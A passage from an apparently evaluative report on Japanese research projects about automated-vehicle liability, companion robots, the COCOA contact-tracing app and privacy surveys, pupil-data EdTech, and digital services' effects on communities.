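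Under Yoshida's scheme, an independent body would collect and analyse the data from a sealed recorder. It would then mediate between the motorist and the vehicle's side over how far each was at fault, relying mainly on the video. The motorist would not have to find the fault in the software. Afterwards, the manufacturers and insurers would settle in arbitration who bears the cost, which is when it would matter whether a sensor or the recognition software had failed. Yoshida doesn't estimate the compensation.

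Lawyers and insurers currently work out fault from handbooks of typical accidents, and Yoshida calls the results a fiction. Working with an electronics industry association, his group examined 255 accident cases, and nearly all the opinions it gathered supported the need for video.

Critics of the proposal say that video takes up too much storage. Yoshida replies that compression can shrink it to a sixtieth of its size, and that the recorder can overwrite old footage unless an event triggers it to save. But this vehicle did not detect that it had hit anyone, so it might not have saved the footage. Yoshida's suggestion of sending data over a network could help if somebody keeps the data long enough for the victim to complain.

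Video also captures passers-by. The Meiji group thinks Japanese data protection law leaves a gap because it lets companies share such images even when they reveal where someone was. In response, the group built software that automatically hides faces and number plates.

The settlement scheme is still a proposal. The group put recorders on ordinary buses in Fukushima so it could replay journeys and accidents in a driving simulator, but Nakano admitted in the fiscal 2022 report that installation problems and faults had prevented any major results. The final report does not describe any accident in which the team used recorded data to reach a settlement.

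Members of the group also helped with a mock trial in December 2022. The trial concerned a Level 2 car, so there was still a human driver to hold responsible, according to *技術会議活動レポート* (Society of Automotive Engineers of Japan, 2023). *レベル４自動運転車の安全な普及のためのガイドライン* (International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences, 2026) states that the division of responsibility after an accident involving a driverless vehicle is still unclear, although robot taxis are starting to operate in Japan.

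### The 35 rules of conduct

The Meiji group put its legal ideas into 35 rules of conduct. Thirteen people, including lawyers, insurance experts and staff of car industry bodies, drafted the rules. Eight rules are about certification and data, 14 about how the vehicle drives, two about other road users, three about the road environment, and eight about accidents and insurance.

日本学術会議's *第 25 期第 9 回 自動運転と共創する未来社会検討小委員会 議事要旨* (2022) records that Yoshida presented requirements for automated vehicles to a subcommittee of the Science Council of Japan. Under these requirements, vehicles must behave in ways that people can predict and later explain, and makers must publish the limits of their systems. A vehicle must also not shift harm onto someone who did not create the danger, or carry a danger from the road to places beside it. These last two requirements fit the survey in which half of respondents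 rejected swerving onto the pavement.

The rules also make it easier for victims to prove their case, and suggest that a manufacturer that keeps updating a vehicle's software may count as one of its operators. It could then owe compensation even if nobody proves a defect.

However, the rules also protect manufacturers. In the fiscal 2021 report, the group expects that if a vehicle follows the rules and still causes an unavoidable injury, it will be hard to prove a product defect or to hold individual designers and officials liable. The group sees this as an advantage because it would help automated vehicles spread. A sceptic might worry that people from the industry helped write the standard that would protect it. The group could reply that the operator could still be liable and that victims would have a quicker route to payment, but this depends on an independent body that does not yet exist.

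Subcommittee members questioned the vagueness of "permitted risk" and the "principle of trust", which allows road users to assume that others will follow traffic rules. Yoshida described the group's rules as a starting point for discussion and said the group would keep revising them.

Nakano cites two Science Council documents as evidence of the project's impact. But he was an officer of the committee behind the 2023 recommendation, *自動運転の社会実装と次世代モビリティによる社会デザイン*, and Tsutsui helped with the council's earlier opinion on ethical, legal and social issues. The documents therefore show that the team had influence, but not that outsiders tested and adopted its ideas. RISTEX's evaluators found it unclear how the findings would feed into technology or regulation. They also wanted the "ethics guidelines" for automated vehicles to give more concrete direction. They may have meant either the 35 rules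 or a separate set by Hikasa Takashi's research group, to which Taniguchi contributed.

### Who goes first in mixed traffic?

Hikasa, a legal scholar at Tama University, now leads a RInCA project of his own on "occupancy and priority" in mixed traffic. Occupancy means who may use a stretch of road, such as whether a slow automated bus may take up a lane. Priority means who goes first when two road users want the same space. Both problems arose when the Kashiwa bus met a parked car and had to pull out in front of other traffic.

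Human drivers often solve these problems by bending the rules. Nakano points out that people routinely tolerate speeding, so an automated vehicle that obeys every limit may obstruct other traffic, but one that speeds with everyone else breaks the law. The public may not forgive automated vehicles for speeding, since Taniguchi's group found that ordinary people judge their rule-breaking more harshly than experts do.

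Yoshida suggested treating automated vehicles like trams, with priority over other traffic within a marked track. This would keep them moving but disadvantage everyone who has to give way. It also conflicts with the view of the 82% of students who want automated cars to expect pedestrians to break the rules. But if vehicles always stop for people who step out, people may learn that they can step out whenever they like. Tsutsui has argued that pedestrians share some responsibility for road safety, though it would be unfair to expect as much of a small child or a blind person as of other pedestrians.

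These are arguments from Nakano's team, and Hikasa may reach different conclusions. Karasawa's project list describes the planned output as a "practical arrangement" of the issues and measures for dealing with them, but gives no methods or interim results for the project, which is still running.

### Robots that people live with

Inatani Tatsuhiko, a law professor at Kyoto University, leads the project on close relationships between people and "co-habitant" robots. The Japanese word he uses, 共棲, means living together, and biologists also use it for symbiosis. It suggests a robot that shares someone's daily life, as a pet does, rather than one that only performs a task. Usami's team also surveyed people about care robots, but Inatani focuses on the relationship between person and robot.

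Inatani's earlier HITE project, on legal responsibility in a "multi-species society", ended in September 2023. His research profile lists seven papers from it, two of them marked as peer-reviewed, along with three books and three talks, including one at an OECD conference. The new project began in October 2023. It seems to still treat robots as another kind of creature in society, but to focus on life at home rather than on responsibility in general.

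Responsibility is harder to assign with companion robots. If a robot learns its owner's habits, receives regular updates from its maker and then injures a visitor, both owner and maker have shaped its behaviour, so Yoshida's argument about manufacturers as joint operators could apply too. But describing robots as a "species" could make it easier for both to blame the machine.

If someone is deeply attached to a robot, its maker could hurt them by changing its personality or ending support, even if the contract allows this.

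The project is still running, and the project list has only its title, leader and dates, with no experiments, fieldwork or papers.

### Taguchi's study of artificial agents

Taguchi Shigeru, a philosopher at Hokkaido University, asked when something people have made stops being a mere thing. His feasibility study covered robots, AI and brain organoids. According to RISTEX's annex to the mid-term report, he thought such creations might soon reach a level where people treat them as "subjects" of some kind.

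The Japanese term, 人工主体, can mean either something that acts or something that has experiences. The English title uses "agents", but a brain organoid does not do much, so its inclusion suggests that Taguchi was also interested in what can have experiences or deserve moral concern. A framework that covers both robots and organoids has to treat acting and having experiences as separate questions, because a robot might act without experiencing anything and an organoid might have experiences without acting.

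Taguchi planned to review the technology and the existing debates. Philosophers, ethicists, scientists and company researchers would then identify the most important problems and design projects for different stages of technical progress. The annex describes this plan but gives no conclusions, and no full project followed.

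## What have the projects on personal data and digital services found?

Yonemura Shigeto, who trained as a doctor before becoming a law professor at the University of Tokyo, led a project on how governments should use mobile-phone data in an epidemic. According to JST's English page on the project, *A Comprehensive Study of Infectious Disease Control Using Mobile Phone-Related Technologies*, privacy concerns can prevent the authorities from collecting or providing complete information. Yonemura thinks this happened in Japan during the COVID-19 pandemic.

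Yonemura's own group dealt mainly with law. Okumura Takashi of the Kitami Institute of Technology led the technical work, and Bito Seiji of Tokyo Medical Center ran surveys and public discussions.

### What phone data can do and what it reveals

| Data | How it can help | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth contacts | Warns people who were close to an infected person | Which phones were near each other, without names or places | Both people need the app |
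| Check-ins by QR code | Warns everyone who visited a venue | Which venues someone visited | Misses contacts anywhere else |
| Location, from GPS or phone masts | Finds people who were in the same place as a patient | Home, workplace, clinics, places of worship | May not show who was in the same room |
| Movement history with card payments | Reconstructs a patient's route | Much of a person's daily life | The most intrusive |

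China, South Korea and Hong Kong combined location data with card payments. Japan's app, COCOA, used only Bluetooth and in principle kept the data on each person's phone. If two users spent 15 minutes within about a metre of each other and one of them later registered a positive test, the other received a warning.

The COCOA contact-tracing app reveals very little about its users, but it also misses most contacts. A quarter of the people Bito surveyed in 2021 had installed it. If a quarter of the population has an app and people meet at random, both people have it in only about 6% of meetings (0.25 × 0.25). The infected person must also register the positive result in the app, and a television programme reported in January 2021 that only 2.7% of people who tested positive had done so.

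In a summary of the technical work for RISTEX, Okumura adds that COCOA could not detect airborne infection over longer distances and might produce many false alarms on crowded commuter trains.

Okumura's alternative, CIRCLE (Computation of Infection Risk via Confidential Locational Entries), estimates risk from the locations of patients and phone users and does not depend on how many people install an app. He had worked on it since 2017 and also had a grant from Japan's medical research agency, so CIRCLE did not come solely from the RISTEX project.

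Okumura says the calculation protects the privacy of both patients and phone users. But if it works for people who never installed an app, it presumably uses data that they never specifically agreed to share. RInCA adviser Nakagawa Hiroshi warned the team that in Europe, location data showing visits to a mosque could expose someone to religious discrimination.

### Did privacy protection make COCOA fail?

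The government decided to build COCOA on 8 May 2020 and released it on 19 June, according to a 2023 review by Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁), *新型コロナウイルス接触確認アプリ（COCOA）の取組に関する総括報告書*. In February 2021 the public learned that the Android version had not been sending contact warnings since the end of September. The developers fixed the fault on 18 February.

郷田, 今井 and 小林 (2023), in *ELSI / RRI INFORMATION MAGAZINE*, report Yonemura as saying that excessive concern for privacy had produced a system in which developers could not notice a malfunction and outsiders could not check whether the app worked.

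The second half of this complaint is stronger than the first. COCOA did not collect contact records centrally, so researchers couldn't use them to measure how many infections it prevented. But the developers could have found that warnings were missing by testing the app on a few of their own phones, without collecting anyone else's data. Yonemura's final report for RISTEX also recommends more thorough testing.

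Okumura's group tried to fill the gap with Folkbears, a research app that does collect contact records. To protect privacy, the group designed it to anonymise phones and record contacts only on the Kitami campus. Preliminary tests showed that Bluetooth missed some contacts and recorded others only intermittently. The group then built a keyring-sized device, the Folkbears Probe, to measure contacts more precisely and compare different apps.

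The group wanted to know what share of risky contacts an app detects, and what share of the contacts it flags are really risky. An app can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If 100 people have risky contacts and the app warns 60 of them, along with 240 people who merely stood near someone on a train, it has found 60% of the risky contacts, but only 20% of its warnings are right.

Yonemura reports that the group built a system for measuring these shares, but gives no measurements. The team had considered trials in Hokkaido, Okinawa and Kobe but worked only at Kitami, because development was slow and it had too few staff. He concedes that the team could not adequately test whether such apps work. The group regularly searched for studies of contact-tracing apps and found fewer than ten by Japanese teams.

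The group also simulated how an app performs early in an outbreak and compared when countries shut their apps down. In November 2023 it held an online discussion with 30 people about whether AI such as ChatGPT could take over some of the phone calls that health centres make to patients and their contacts. These calls were a bottleneck during the pandemic. This discussion was the project's most direct work on AI.

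### What would persuade people to use such an app?

In 2021 Bito's group asked 1,058 people about adding more intrusive functions to COCOA. About 34% were strongly resistant or absolutely opposed to the most intrusive one, which would let the government collect data on every user's movements. The share fell to about 30% when respondents were also told that the app would halve the spread of infection.

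The group also asked people how large a discount on their phone bill they would want in return, and 37% said they would refuse whatever the discount. Yonemura concludes that benefits to society, but not discounts, make people more willing to use an app.

The survey only weakly supports this contrast. The promise of halving infections moved only about four people in a hundred out of the strongly resistant group. We can't compare this directly with the result for discounts, because that question offered different answers. About 63% of respondents named a discount at which they would accept the app.

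A second survey, in October 2022, used a better method called conjoint analysis. In *Survey of Citizens’ Preferences for Combined Contact Tracing App Features*, Bito, Hayashi and colleagues asked two groups of 500 people to rank nine versions of an app, then worked out how much each feature affected the rankings. One group imagined that the health ministry ran the app, and the other imagined that an internet retailer did.

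| Feature | Least to most on offer | Weight, ministry's app | Weight, company's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's right to use the data | None, up to broad use including advertising | 42.6% | 45.9% |
| Benefit to the public | Unknown, up to halving infections and hospital admissions | 29.5% | 32.9% |
| Benefit to the user's health | Contact warning, up to priority tests and examinations | 22.7% | 14.0% |
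| Monthly discount | None, up to 1,500 yen | 5.3% | 7.2% |

A feature's weight is the gap in popularity between its most and least popular versions, divided by the sum of these gaps for all four features. For the ministry's app, the gap for data rights was 0.539 and the four gaps added up to 1.268, so data rights had a weight of about 42.5%. The weights therefore depend on which versions the researchers offered. If they had offered a discount of 10,000 yen a month, money would probably have had a larger weight.

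The same people also ranked apps that required their name, phone number and email address. Whether the operator could share data with third parties had a weight of about 53% in both groups. The discount came second, at 21% for the ministry's app and 26% for the company's, which also suggests that people care about money.

Bito and colleagues conclude that people were hardly concerned about an app collecting data on their movements, as long as nobody misused it or passed it on. They suggest that designers of future apps consider collecting this data, after explaining this to the public and getting consent, instead of simply collecting as little as possible.

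This recommendation rests on a very imprecise estimate. For the ministry's app, collecting all movements scored −0.134, with a standard error of 0.213. People may therefore not have minded it at all, or may have minded it about as much as the sharing of identifiable data, which scored −0.528. The evidence against sharing is clearer, since both groups gave it far more weight than anything else.

Respondents were also most resistant to private organisations using their data for infection control, less resistant to the government and least resistant to medical institutions. In the group that ranked the ministry's app, 69% were resistant to use by private organisations, 60% to use by the government and 53% to use by medical institutions. All respondents came from a survey company's online panel, so they may not represent Japan as a whole.

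Toriumi Fujio, a computer scientist in Okumura's group, searched Twitter for opinions about COCOA but found little discussion of it, and stopped once the app shut down. Yonemura notes in the final report for RISTEX that handling private information can easily provoke criticism and online outrage, but COCOA apparently provoked little of either on Twitter.

### Yonemura's case against relying on consent

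Yonemura identifies two legal obstacles to using data in the pandemic. One was that each local authority had its own personal data ordinance, with its own definitions. When the messaging company LINE helped survey people about fever, nearly half of Japan's prefectures could not take part because they needed approval from their own review boards. An amendment to the national law removed this obstacle during the project.

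The other obstacle, in Yonemura's view, is that Japanese institutions treat consent as the only proper basis for using data. The law requires consent mainly for sensitive information and has exceptions for protecting life and public health, but officials and companies read those exceptions narrowly. They also read the secrecy of communications broadly, so more phone data counts as protected.

Yonemura thinks this does harm because useful data goes unused, and a company that has obtained a formal click of agreement may do little else to protect people. Before the project began, he had proposed a basic law on medical information that would protect privacy without always depending on consent. He now says Japan also needs more specific laws.

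One risk of not requiring consent is that the state decides for itself what an emergency justifies and keeps the data afterwards. Yonemura's team discussed safeguards against this, including transparency, rules against reusing data for other purposes, and protection from discrimination. Rules against reuse would also address what respondents in Bito's second survey disliked most.

It is harder to say when using the data would be justified. Yonemura wants to weigh the loss of privacy against the benefit to public health, but nobody knows how large that benefit is for either COCOA or CIRCLE. He observes that Asian countries with more compulsory measures seem to have controlled infection better than Europe, where apps relied on consent. But those countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of using phone data.

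The team members found it extremely difficult to agree. They put the points they agreed on into three recommendations and left the rest for a volume of essays. The recommendations are a review of COCOA, basic principles for how public authorities should obtain and use personal data in a pandemic, and an outline procedure for developing and running emergency apps. Bito's group published them on its website and held an online panel about them in September 2023, with 50 participants. The team had given the volume of essays a provisional title and promised it by March 2024, but a search in December 2026 did not find it.

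In May 2024 RISTEX's evaluators concluded that the project had largely met its goals but that its results were "limited" (限定的). They found that the project had not shown CIRCLE would help control infection, and they regretted that the team hadn't compared its surveys more fully with other research. The conflict between privacy and public health was already well known, so they wanted to know which measures would be both workable and justified. They also said the public events mostly provided information, when the programme had wanted real dialogue.

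Part of the trouble was practical. Yonemura spent some of the grant period abroad, and the team struggled to hire staff.

### Pupils' data and software that reads faces

Consent is an even weaker safeguard in schools, because children have to attend and their parents may not feel free to object. Kano Kei of Shiga University studies the issues raised by educational technology (EdTech) that collects and analyses data about pupils.

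Kano's team carried out a feasibility study in the winter of 2021–22 to identify problems specific to education and to Japan. Three ministries were already running programmes that laid the groundwork for using pupils' data. The team planned to learn from the United States, where problems had already appeared, and to interview people with a stake in the technology.

According to the summary of the full project in RISTEX's annex, EdTech ranges from established tools, such as computerised tests, to experimental ones that recognise faces or try to measure emotions, concentration and personal worries. Kano's team analyses these tools in terms of legal principles, legal rules and cultural background. It planned case studies of countries that use more EdTech, followed by recommendations. The summary dates from the project's first year, so it describes these plans but not their results.

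If a school used cameras to estimate how well each pupil was concentrating, the legal principles would include the child's rights to education and privacy. A pupil who knows that software is scoring their face may concentrate on looking attentive, which would harm the learning the software is meant to support.

The legal rules are more specific and determine what the school must tell parents, whether it needs their agreement, how long it can keep the scores and whether the software company can reuse them. A school could follow all these rules and still violate a principle, for instance if it got every parent's signature but gave them no real alternative.

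Cultural background affects what people count as concentration and whether they feel able to complain. Parents may see the software as an extension of how teachers already watch pupils' faces. But a teacher who misjudges a daydreaming child can ask what the child is thinking about, and usually doesn't keep a numerical record of the mistake.

None of the three categories directly covers whether the software works. It could misjudge a pupil who stares out of the window while thinking hard about the lesson. Kano could treat accuracy as part of the legal principles, because an intrusion that achieves nothing is hard to justify. But as COCOA shows, it would be safer to settle first whether the software works.

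### AI in mental health

Takahashi's feasibility study is about AI in mental health, where software may also infer what someone is feeling. JST's grant list does not describe the study's methods or findings.

Takahashi's subject raises some of the same problems as Yonemura's and Kano's. A person in distress may agree to share intimate information without thinking about who else could see it. A system that looks for signs of suicidal thinking can also miss cases or raise false alarms, as a contact-tracing app can. Someone it misses may not get help, and a false alarm could lead to an unwanted intervention and make that person less willing to speak openly again. These are reasons for studying the subject, not findings from Takahashi's study.

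### Do digital services weaken communities?

Deguchi Yasuo, a philosopher at Kyoto University, is concerned about harm that could occur even if a service is accurate and keeps everyone's data safe. His feasibility study distinguished the problems of particular technologies, such as robots or electronic government, from the effects of living in a city where all the infrastructure is "smart". He thought living in such a city could irreversibly change people's whole way of life.

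The full project's team calls one such change the "WE problem". According to the summary in RISTEX's annex, the team's main worry is that slogans about digital technology making individuals more capable encourage people to see themselves as self-sufficient. Their communities, online and offline, then become poorer or turn into mere crowds, which Deguchi calls "mobism".

Suppose an older man who can no longer carry his shopping starts using a delivery app. His neighbour, who used to bring his groceries and stay for tea, now has no reason to visit. The man feels more independent, although he now depends on warehouse workers, a driver and a software company. Deguchi could say that the app has only hidden the people he relies on, without making him self-sufficient.

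However, Deguchi's argument depends on a factual claim about what people do with their new independence, and the summary contains no data on this. The neighbour might still come for tea, and might enjoy it more without the shopping. People also use digital services to organise festivals and stay in touch with relatives, and communities can weaken for other reasons, such as ageing or long commutes.

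The project team planned to develop a general set of indicators for how digital services affect a community, and to use them in its trials of digital tools in Echizen and along the Odakyu railway line. The project's summary was written in its first year and contains no results from either place.

If the team's only indicator were how often people interact, a busy online group would look like a healthy community even if its members would never help each other. The team would need to ask, for example, whom people could call on in an emergency. It would also need to follow similar neighbourhoods without the new services, to tell whether the services or something else had changed people's relationships.
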